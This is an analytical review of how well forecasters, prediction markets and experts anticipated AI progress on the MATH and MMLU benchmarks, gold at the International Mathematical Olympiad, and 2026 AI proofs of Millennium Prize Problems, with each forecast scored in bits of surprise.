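The Forecasting Research Institute collected a larger set of forecasts in a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other.

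The participants first made forecasts on their own. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts after another round of debate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), people typically spent dozens of hours on this. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

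Minerva came out near the start of the tournament and scored 50.3% on MATH. At the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. Most of them apparently hadn't heard of Minerva. By October they had raised their forecasts a great deal. One participant cited Steinhardt's review of the Hypermind forecasts as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

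When the institute later scored the final forecasts, it reported the probabilities that each group had given to the scores that programs actually reached:

| Test | AI experts | Surprisal | Superforecasters | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| MMLU | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |

For example, the superforecasters' 9.3% on MATH gives log2(1/0.093), or 3.4 bits, a little rarer than three heads in a row.

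These percentages are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, since the chance of one exact score would be tiny. The experts' MATH forecast fits this interpretation. Their median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so a score with a 21.4% chance of being reached or exceeded would fall between them. A score in that range is about what one would expect, since the record was 69.6% in the middle of 2023 and 94.8% at the end of 2024.

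If this is what the percentages mean, the experts did fairly well. All three results landed above their median, which would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster one time in eight even if the tests were independent. The superforecasters' record is harder to explain by luck. All three results fell in the top 20.1% of their distributions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the tests were independent. But they weren't, because one new model can set records on several tests at once, as GPT-4 did on MMLU and, after fine-tuning, on MATH. If the three scores always rose and fell together, the chance would be about 20%, so the true figure is somewhere in between. Both groups were further off on a fourth question, about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

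The best-informed people sometimes did not contribute to these forecasts. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament later said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. He thought it would be wrong to use information a company had given him in confidence. Some of outsiders' surprise was at a result that already existed, as with AlphaGo's secret match against Fan Hui.

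### Why the forecasts were too low

Forecasters in August 2021 had almost no past scores to work with. The only published MATH scores were the seven in the paper that introduced the test. They came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes and ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to score 40%, which made rapid progress look nearly impossible. One can roughly reproduce this estimate from their GPT-2 results. The smallest version, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. A fifteenfold increase in size added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33 points from 6.9% to 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion times 10^26 is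 about 10^35.

This takes a trend measured over little more than one tenfold increase in model size and extends it across 26, while accounting only for size. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote, correctly, that progress would probably require new methods, rather than concluding that scores would stay low. Their own experiments pointed to one such method, training on extra mathematics exercises. The smallest model trained this way did about as well as one 130 times larger, so good training material was equivalent to about two tenfold increases in size.

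The benefit of written-out reasoning was harder to foresee. People solve such problems by working through the steps, but the models in the 2021 MATH paper did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. This gave a forecaster who read the paper carefully a reason to doubt that writing out solutions would ever help much. A year later, Minerva, trained on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text, wrote out its solutions and took a majority vote over many attempts.

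Scores can also rise suddenly when problems have several steps. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 59% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 7% of the time (0.59^5). If it improves to 87% per step, it will solve the problem about half the time. Real problems vary in length and the errors aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can improve steadily with little change in its score until it is good enough to finish whole solutions.

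In his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, Lifland says he made two mistakes. He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn so many of them to language models. People who extended the old trend in Go had made a similar mistake. He also overlooked how quickly scores had risen on other new language tests. On SuperGLUE, programs had passed the human score in about a year and a half. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed to LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. That rise was almost the same as Minerva's, and it happened before anyone made the MATH forecasts.

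Lifland still didn't think the misses on MATH and MMLU should change people's views of AI progress very much. An earlier analysis of the AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that users made the opposite error, expecting more progress than there was. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding.

Forecasters could have allowed for a breakthrough like Google's Minerva, even though nobody could have predicted the week it would be published. Suppose a forecaster had given a 25% chance to a breakthrough within the year, and thought it could bring the score to anywhere between 15% and 75%. The chance of a score of 50% or more would then have been about 10%, which corresponds to 3.3 bits of surprise. The forecaster's median score could still have been around 10%, lower than Hypermind's 12.7%, because in most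 cases no breakthrough would have come in time. The forecasters' main error for 2022 was therefore giving so little probability to high scores. Lifland later said that he would probably have given high scores more probability if Hypermind had let him combine several distributions into one, as Metaculus does.

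## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Unlike the MATH benchmark, it requires proofs. When AI systems scored high enough for a gold medal in July 2025, one AI commentator wrote that this had happened "much sooner than was predicted by most experts". Forecasters had been estimating the probability of this since 2021, so we can compare the claim with their estimates from four years, one year and one week beforehand.

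### The contest and the results

Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Expert graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. They rarely give partial credit, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so Problems 3 and 6 tend to be the hardest.

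The score needed for gold changes from year to year because gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, four complete solutions were enough in three of the ten years before 2025, and five were needed in the other seven. Someone forecasting an AI gold therefore has to guess both how good the AI will be and how hard the contestants will find the problems.

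In July 2024 two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then had several days to work on them.

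On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits. The contest's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results closely when a company hasn't disclosed its methods in advance. For example, a team that makes many attempts and submits only the best can score far higher than a single contestant would.

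A year later, AI systems got perfect scores. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, earned all 42 points. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that a system from Huawei also got a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched this, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). An investor gave the same problems to four other AI systems and reported that each earned 42 points.

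### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued publicly and at length about how AI would develop. They looked for near-future events they disagreed about, and one of the few they found was an AI winning gold at the IMO. Christiano set out both forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They didn't stake any money.

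Christiano's first reaction was that gold by 2025 was out of the question, but he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He ended with an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He thought a bronze or silver was much more likely, perhaps 20%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold. Christiano offered him the chance to raise that figure, and when he didn't, Christiano treated his estimate as 16%.

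These numbers determine how far the outcome should shift a reader's trust from one man to the other:

- If an AI wins gold, the ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2, or 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favour.
- If none does, the ratio is 0.92/0.84 = 1.095, or 0.13 bits in Christiano's favour.

A reader who initially trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, a move from 50% to 67%. Without a gold, the reader would have moved only from 50% to 52% towards Christiano. Both men thought a gold unlikely, so its absence would have been very weak evidence, and it would have taken about eight such outcomes to balance one gold.

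One commenter objected that a factor of two was far too much and suggested 1.05, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the factor of two into a footnote. The bet compared forecasts that each man had made after a few hours' thought, but readers mostly wanted to know whose general view of AI was right.

Christiano said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That change would double his odds too, from 1:3 to 2:3.

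#### The hardest problem

Christiano was more confident about the hardest problem than about gold because luck plays a smaller part in it. An AI had four chances at gold, and in one of those years the problems might happen to suit machines. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought that in 2015, for example, a specialised program might have scored 35 points while still being far from able to solve Problem 6. Christiano was most convinced that machines would find the hardest and most unusual problems very difficult.

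He defined "hardest" in advance as Problem 6, with two exceptions. Problem 3 counted instead if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. The second exception applied in 2024. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which almost no human contestant had managed, but failed Problem 3, which counted as the hardest. In 2025 Problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and neither company's model solved it.

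Christiano lost on gold, but no AI solved the hardest problem in any of the four years. He had written that gold without the hardest problem would change his mind in the same direction as solving it would, but by less. How much the result should change a reader's mind depends on the probability Yudkowsky would have given to gold without the hardest problem, which he never stated. Suppose that any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also win gold. Christiano's 8% for gold then consists of 4% for both and 4% for gold alone. If Yudkowsky would have split his 16% evenly, giving 8% to gold alone, the 2025 result was twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's. But if he would have given 12% to both and 4% to gold alone, the result was equally likely on either view and is no reason to trust him more.

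AI systems solved the hardest problem in 2026, when they earned perfect scores, one year after the period Christiano's forecast covered. He had given this a 4% chance over four contests. If that chance was spread evenly, it implies about 5% over five contests, which makes the 2026 result a surprise of 4.3 bits.

#### How they settled it

The wording of the bet was ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained what he would accept in a comment on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wanted a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough problems completely, within the time limits and with one final proof for each. He would accept a company's own grading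 if it looked defensible. If the bet had also allowed an AI to try the 2025 problems later in the year, he would have put the probability at 10% instead of 8%.

After the announcements, he confirmed that the event had happened, and the market resolved "yes". He doesn't seem to have needed the finer rules, but because he had written them down beforehand, he couldn't tighten them afterwards.

In the same comment, he called his first, more extreme guesses a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks are in one's own field. He had adjusted them within a week without seeing any new AI results, but he thought a wish to stay consistent had kept his final figure too low. Even before the 2025 contest, he thought public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, which fits an 8% forecast fairly well. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the topic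 because they disagreed most about it, and letting an opponent choose among all one's forecasts tends to lead to a bet on one of the worst.

### What others expected in 2021 and 2022

Christiano's 8% was close to the domain experts' forecast in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The result was therefore a surprise of 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters.

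Three contests remained between the end of the tournament and the deadline. If the chance of gold had been the same in each contest, a 2.3% chance over the three would imply a median wait of about 90 years, and an 8.6% chance a median wait of 23 years. Few superforecasters probably expected to wait until the 2110s. They probably thought that gold was almost impossible in the next few years and would become more likely later, so they were badly wrong mainly about the near future.

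Metaculus users were more optimistic in the same year. Their question, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), opened in March 2021. After the 2025 results, someone posted a list of median dates that apparently comes from it. The last two columns apply the formula for a constant yearly chance:

| Forecast made in | Median year | Wait | Implied chance by July 2025 | Surprisal |
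|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 22 years | 12% | 3.1 bits |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 7 years | 26% | 2.0 bits |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 5 years | 24% | 2.0 bits |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 29% | 1.8 bits |

These figures probably overstate the surprise, because the question counts only open-source AI and neither of the 2025 models was open-source. Someone who puts the chance that an open-source AI would win gold at 26% should put the chance that any AI would win gold at least that high.

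The median forecast moved 14 years earlier between July 2021 and July 2022, more than in all the later years combined. During that year OpenAI published its work on formal proofs, and Google released Minerva. Surveys of AI researchers show a similar shift for the Putnam, the leading mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In 2016, the median date researchers gave for AI to match the best entrants was 2051, 35 years away. In 2022, it was 2027, five years away. Much of the surprise about competition mathematics had therefore come by 2022, three years before the golds.

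One reader of Christiano's post went higher, giving gold by 2025 a 30% chance. Another set up a market about the bet on Manifold, a website where people trade predictions using play money, and a third reported betting its price down from 58% to 40%. Manifold was new, and a later commenter remembered the market's "odd behavior at first", so these prices deserve little weight. Still, the probabilities published in 2022 for nearly the same event included 2.3%, 8%, 16%, 30% and 40%. By choosing among them, a journalist could have reported that experts thought it almost impossible or that the odds were close to even.

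### From the silver medal to the week before the gold

The silver-medal result of July 2024 changed forecasts more than any other recorded event. The market on the bet rose 20 percentage points after an early report, which its publisher soon retracted, and 30 points after DeepMind's announcement. It stood at 69% soon afterwards. AlphaProof had fallen just short of gold, and its most obvious remaining weakness was speed.

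A second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. By the end of January 2025, its 52 traders had set the price at 77%. The price fell to 51% by 24 May and 38% by 9 July, six days before the contest. The bet's market also fell, from 82% early in the year to 45% by 12 July.

In their comments, traders gave several reasons for doubting that AI would win gold. In the spring, researchers had tested the leading language models on the United States olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO, and the models scored under 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out soon afterwards, got only about a quarter of the points. The companies had trained their models mainly on problems with short answers, and the models didn't seem to have learned to write proofs. AlphaProof had been weak at combinatorics, and DeepMind had hardly mentioned it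 since the silver. One trader bought "no" after hearing an interview with Terence Tao, who seemed to imply that AI couldn't manage the time limit. The trader thought Tao might have inside information.

The traders reacted sensibly to the information they had. A company with a system ready for gold might have been expected to show some sign of it, so each month of silence made it less likely that such a system existed. But the models that won were new and unreleased. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the result used recently developed techniques and was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI".

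The same event was therefore a large surprise, almost no surprise or a moderate one, depending on when people made the forecast:

| Forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, February 2022 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky, as Christiano scored him | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Manifold, bet market, after the 2024 silver | 69% | 0.5 bits |
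| Manifold, 2025 contest, by January 2025 | 77% | 0.4 bits |
| Manifold, 2025 contest, by 24 May 2025 | 51% | 1.0 bits |
| Manifold, 2025 contest, by 9 July 2025 | 38% | 1.4 bits |

The forecasts were more accurate six months before the contest than one week before, even though forecasts usually improve as an event approaches. A single event can't show that the earlier traders had better reasons.

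The OpenAI researcher also said that many people had considered the milestone "years away". That was true of most forecasts from 2022, but by the summer of 2025 few people on forecasting sites still thought so. The market on gold by 2028, one of the related markets listed on Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*, stood at 93% by early June. Traders were mostly unsure whether it would happen that July or a year or two later.

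### Which AI had to win

Some of the differences between forecasts came from rules about which models counted. On 4 July 2025, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12%, while markets that counted unreleased models were around 40%. Only nine people had traded on it, but their doubts were justified. A similar market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved "no" ten days after OpenAI's announcement. One trader objected that researchers had just reported solving five of the problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled many attempts. The solutions were publicly available by then, so it was hard to rule out that the researchers' knowledge of them had helped.

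Real-money markets also gave lower odds than Manifold. At one point a Manifold user put them at 30%, against Manifold's 70%. Another user guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI, which was probably right. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the organisers of two competitions for open AI systems to decide the result. Another exchange relied on the same organisers, and its "yes" shares ended up trading at a tenth of a cent, although two companies had announced golds. The 30% was therefore probably far below the traders' estimate for AI in general.

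The list of median dates for the Metaculus question has the same problem. It ends with "2025 (now)", the year AI systems won gold, but the question was about an open-source system winning gold. None had yet done so, so Metaculus kept the question open afterwards, with an estimate of August 2026.

#### A general language model

Forecasters paid less attention to what kind of AI would win gold. Many who expected a gold in 2025 were thinking of a program like AlphaProof, which was built for formal mathematics. A few weeks before the contest, a Manifold trader wrote that "something like AlphaProof would be the most likely". But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both won gold with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and OpenAI said it had done very little work specifically for the IMO.

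Before the contest, Epoch AI published separate forecasts for AlphaProof-like systems and language models. It gave a 70% chance that an AlphaProof-like system would win gold, provided that Google released its results. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, which would mean a bronze or silver, and a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution to any problem.

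Solving five of the six problems requires solving Problem 3 or Problem 6, so Epoch AI's forecast implied at most a 5% chance of what the two companies' models did. The result was therefore a surprise of at least 4.3 bits. A gold by the kind of system Epoch AI expected would have been a surprise of only 0.5 bits. A week before the contest, whether an AI would win gold was close to an open question, but Epoch AI, at least, considered a gold for a general language model improbable. There doesn't seem to have been a market on that narrower event.

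### Did the gold require anything new?

In August, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal was weak evidence of progress. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the United States team, who rates an easy problem about 5 and a "brutal" one 50. The models solved the five problems rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, but not Problem 6, which was rated 50. In May, an unreleased version of Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where a new ability would have been apparent.

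The solutions support this. Problem 3 concerns functions that satisfy a divisibility condition, and it can be solved by trying prime numbers and following up the results. The models did this, as human contestants do. Problem 1 is to find how many lines of a certain kind can be among those covering a triangle of points. If the triangle is large enough, one of the lines must run along a side. A person who notices this can remove that line, leaving a smaller triangle of the same kind, and repeat this until only a very small case remains. The models proved the same step with paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they couldn't picture it.

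This is a good argument against believing that the models had become creative mathematicians. It doesn't show that the gold was likely, because solving one problem is much easier than solving five of the same difficulty in a row. As with the steps of a single MATH problem, the chances multiply. A model with a 50% chance on each of the five easier problems will solve them all only 3% of the time, and one with a 90% chance will do so 59% of the time. Epoch AI accepts that the models had become more reliable, since they submitted one solution to each problem and none of their solutions to these five had a logical gap. The public models were far less reliable. In tests on the same problems, none solved Problem 1, the easiest for people.

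Epoch AI's 5% forecast also counts against the idea that an informed observer would have expected the gold, though bad luck explains part of the miss. Problem 3 is usually very hard, but more than 15% of contestants solved it in 2025, a larger share than in any of the previous ten years. At least five of the 2025 problems had a difficulty rating of 25 or lower, which was true of only two of the 26 contests from 2000 to 2025, or about 8%. A forecaster who thought language models would win gold only if the problems were this easy would have given them an 8% chance. The gold would then have been a surprise of 3.7 bits, even though the forecaster could still have judged the models' ability correctly.

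### The argument from task length

Another argument holds that anyone could have predicted the gold from work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a task a system can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. A forum post written after the announcement made the calculation as follows:

1. OpenAI's model o3 could do tasks of 20 minutes with 80% success.
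2. It had come out three months before the contest, and companies have their models for about six months before release, so the best secret models should be nine months ahead of it.
3. In mathematics, the length doubles about every three months, which gives three doublings in nine months.
4. Three doublings turn 20 minutes into 160.
5. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so a gold was "not unlikely".

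One reader replied that if somebody had predicted the gold, the author would have written "was predicted", and that "was predictable" suggested some adjusting after the fact. There was room for adjustment, because the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If the task length doubles every four months instead of three, the estimate falls from 160 minutes to 95, which is barely enough. If it doubles every six months, the estimate is 57 minutes. Keeping the three-month doubling but leaving out the guess about secret models gives 40 minutes. The post also had to assume that METR's figure for o3, which came mostly from software tasks, applied to proofs.

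The same reader used the method to reach the opposite conclusion. In May, the unreleased version of Gemini had scored about 50% on the United States olympiad. Going from 50% to 80% success on tasks of the same length takes about two doublings, or six months, but the IMO was only two months away.

The post's author answered that he had also used METR's research to predict the gold in advance. He didn't point to a dated forecast, so this is only a recollection. The trend may still help predict later results, but it is much weaker evidence of what people expected in July 2025 than the market prices are.

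A bet from early 2023 is better evidence that some people expected the gold. A forum user staked $500 at even odds that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026, so he must have thought it more likely than not when the Metaculus median was still 2028 or 2029. Like Feng-hsiung Hsu with Go, he was right about the date but less accurate about the method. After the 2024 silver, he explained that he had expected a language model to guide a search through proofs, with the system learning from its own attempts as DeepMind's game-playing programs had. This describes AlphaProof fairly well, but OpenAI's model won gold without any formal proof system.

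## Open mathematical problems solved in 2026

In 2026 AI systems also solved famous problems that no one had solved before, unlike olympiad problems, whose setters already know the solutions. Two were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before 2026.

### The two Millennium problems

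The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smoothly flowing fluid could "blow up", with a tiny part of it reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen. The proof's example is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, using several million dollars of computing. Another model then rewrote the proof in Lean so that a computer could check every step.

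The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any given number. Up to a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis allows the estimate to be off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean and reports that independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers by the next day.

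Nearly all mathematicians assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the surprise was the date of the proof. Opinion on Navier–Stokes had changed gradually. Diego Córdoba, whose methods both AI teams relied on, told Quanta Magazine that "ten years ago, nobody believed" in a blowup.

### Forecasts about the Millennium problems in 2024 and 2025

Forecasters mostly estimated when AI would solve any Millennium Prize Problem, rather than a specific one. In November 2024, 73 Metaculus users answered a question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. They gave this a 1% chance of happening before July 2025, and it didn't happen.

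People at AI companies were more optimistic. According to the note *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, two leaders of Harmonic, which builds AI for mathematics, thought in 2024 that people and AI together might solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029. Both happened before those dates, but "might" could mean almost any probability.

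In January 2025 Demis Hassabis made a bolder forecast, saying that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". Later press reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it twenty months after his forecast, two months later than the longer of his estimates. As with his 2015 remark about Go, outsiders couldn't examine the project he was describing.

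In summer 2025, traders on Manifold gave quite different probabilities for nearly the same event. In July, 173 traders on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. In another market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, 46 traders put the chance of this happening from 2025 to 2029 at 55%.

The largest set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started in 2025. Between 18 August and 15 September of that year, FRI asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem". LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

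These forecasts are hard to interpret because the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for at least two years. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and a co-author of FRI's work on LEAP, explains in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, which would require a proof to be published by the end of 2028. Many of the experts probably overlooked the rule, since it makes their 10% for 2027 far too high.

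The table shows the probability of a solution by 8 September 2026 implied by each forecast, assuming a constant chance over time. The experts' figure is a range because they may or may not have allowed for the two-year delay. The Metaculus line comes from *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also required publication in a journal.

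| Forecast | Stated probability | Implied chance by 8 September 2026 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 173 traders, July 2025 | 31% before 2030 | 9% | 3.5 bits |
| Manifold, 46 traders, July 2025 | 55% before 2030 | 19% | 2.4 bits |
| Metaculus, 18 users, August 2025 | 27% before 2030 | 7% | 3.8 bits |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030 | 4–7% | 3.9–4.6 bits |
| Mayland, same question | 40% by 2030 | 14% | 2.8 bits |

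A year beforehand, the Navier–Stokes result was about as surprising as Olympiad gold was to experts in 2022. The experts' estimate of a 4–7% chance per year was close to what they would have estimated if they had ignored AI, since mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years, or 4% a year.

The more sceptical experts argued that these problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and perhaps a new kind of AI. For Navier–Stokes, much of the conceptual work already existed. Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to build a blowup from an infinite series of layers, but their version needed an irregular outside force, and the prize problem allows only a smooth one. The AI agents found a way to do it with a smooth force. Two weeks later, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians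 weren't learning much from the solution. The sceptics may have been right that the AI of 2026 would have few deep ideas, but wrong to think it would need them to solve this problem.

The Olympiad golds of July 2025 hardly affected the forecasts. On the Metaculus question in the table, the median date moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to August 2035 in August 2025, although fewer than twenty people took part. In November 2025, Metaculus users expected the next Millennium problem to be solved in September 2031. On a separate question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 230 users gave a 38% chance that AI would solve it. Together, these two forecasts imply only a 3% or 4% chance that AI would solve one by September 2026, equivalent to nearly 5 bits of surprise.

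### What changed during 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Williams calls it the first somewhat famous problem settled by a language model. Three weeks later, Howlett (2026) wrote in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that whenever he asked mathematicians which Millennium problem would be solved next, some had lately begun to name Navier–Stokes, which experts had once told him was centuries beyond their reach. Several prominent mathematicians thought a solution was close.

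The September result would have astonished a reader who followed only the 2025 forecasts, but someone who spoke to specialists in June would have been much less surprised. Howlett gives no probabilities, and some of the mathematicians he interviewed doubted that AI would get very far. The specialists were also responding partly to progress by human mathematicians. By late summer there were rumours, too. OpenAI says that it started work on Navier–Stokes because it had heard that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a Millennium problem, though they had not quite done so.

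Meanwhile, mathematicians were using AI much more. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Papers good enough for a top journal

Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers on when AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. The median forecast was 2066 in the 2016 survey, 50 years away, and 2037 in the 2022 survey, 15 years away.

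The 2026 results don't settle this question, because the survey item describes a system that routinely proves such theorems and also comes up with them. Somebody else chose the Riemann hypothesis as a worthwhile problem more than 150 years ago. A company can also put 10,000 agents to work on one famous problem, but it couldn't afford to do that for every journal paper. On the other hand, most papers in top journals solve much easier problems than the Riemann hypothesis, so a system could pass either test first.

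The mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI passing a version of the journal test in March 2025. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he offered three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would independently write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*. He stood to lose $750 or win $250, so the bet made sense only if he thought the chance of losing was under 25%. Assuming a constant rate, this implies at most about an 8% chance of losing within the first seventeen months, so a loss by then would be at least 3.6 bits of surprise.

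Litt conceded after seventeen months, in August 2026, when OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems. He didn't think AI had met the terms yet, but expected it to do so very soon. He said he had been wrong about both the timing and how AI would get there. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but he said the models were doing good work in only "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. In his view, they still lacked some human skills but made up for them with other strengths, such as vast knowledge.

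His earlier statements are consistent with this account. In the original exchange he said AI would probably do high-quality research within a couple of decades. In January 2026 he gave an interview that Epoch AI published as *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Seven months later he had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress, but still thought the models' abilities were very uneven.

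Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog post that grades forecasts from that January, reaches a similar verdict. One gave about a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 AI could write, from scratch, a paper for a top mathematics or computer science venue. By 13 August the blogger thought AI had met this "in spirit", which at 20% amounts to 2.3 bits of surprise, but readers objected that AI still explained its work too badly to write such a paper. Another of the forecasts gave a 20% chance that AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests, which was still far off in August.

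### How forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis moved

In July 2025, Metaculus users' median date for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis was April 2044, according to a list beside casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* They gave a 25% chance of a resolution before June 2030. The chance of a proof by 20 November 2026 was between 5% and 8%, depending on whether one starts from the median or the June 2030 date. A proof by then would correspond to 3.7 to 4.3 bits of surprise.

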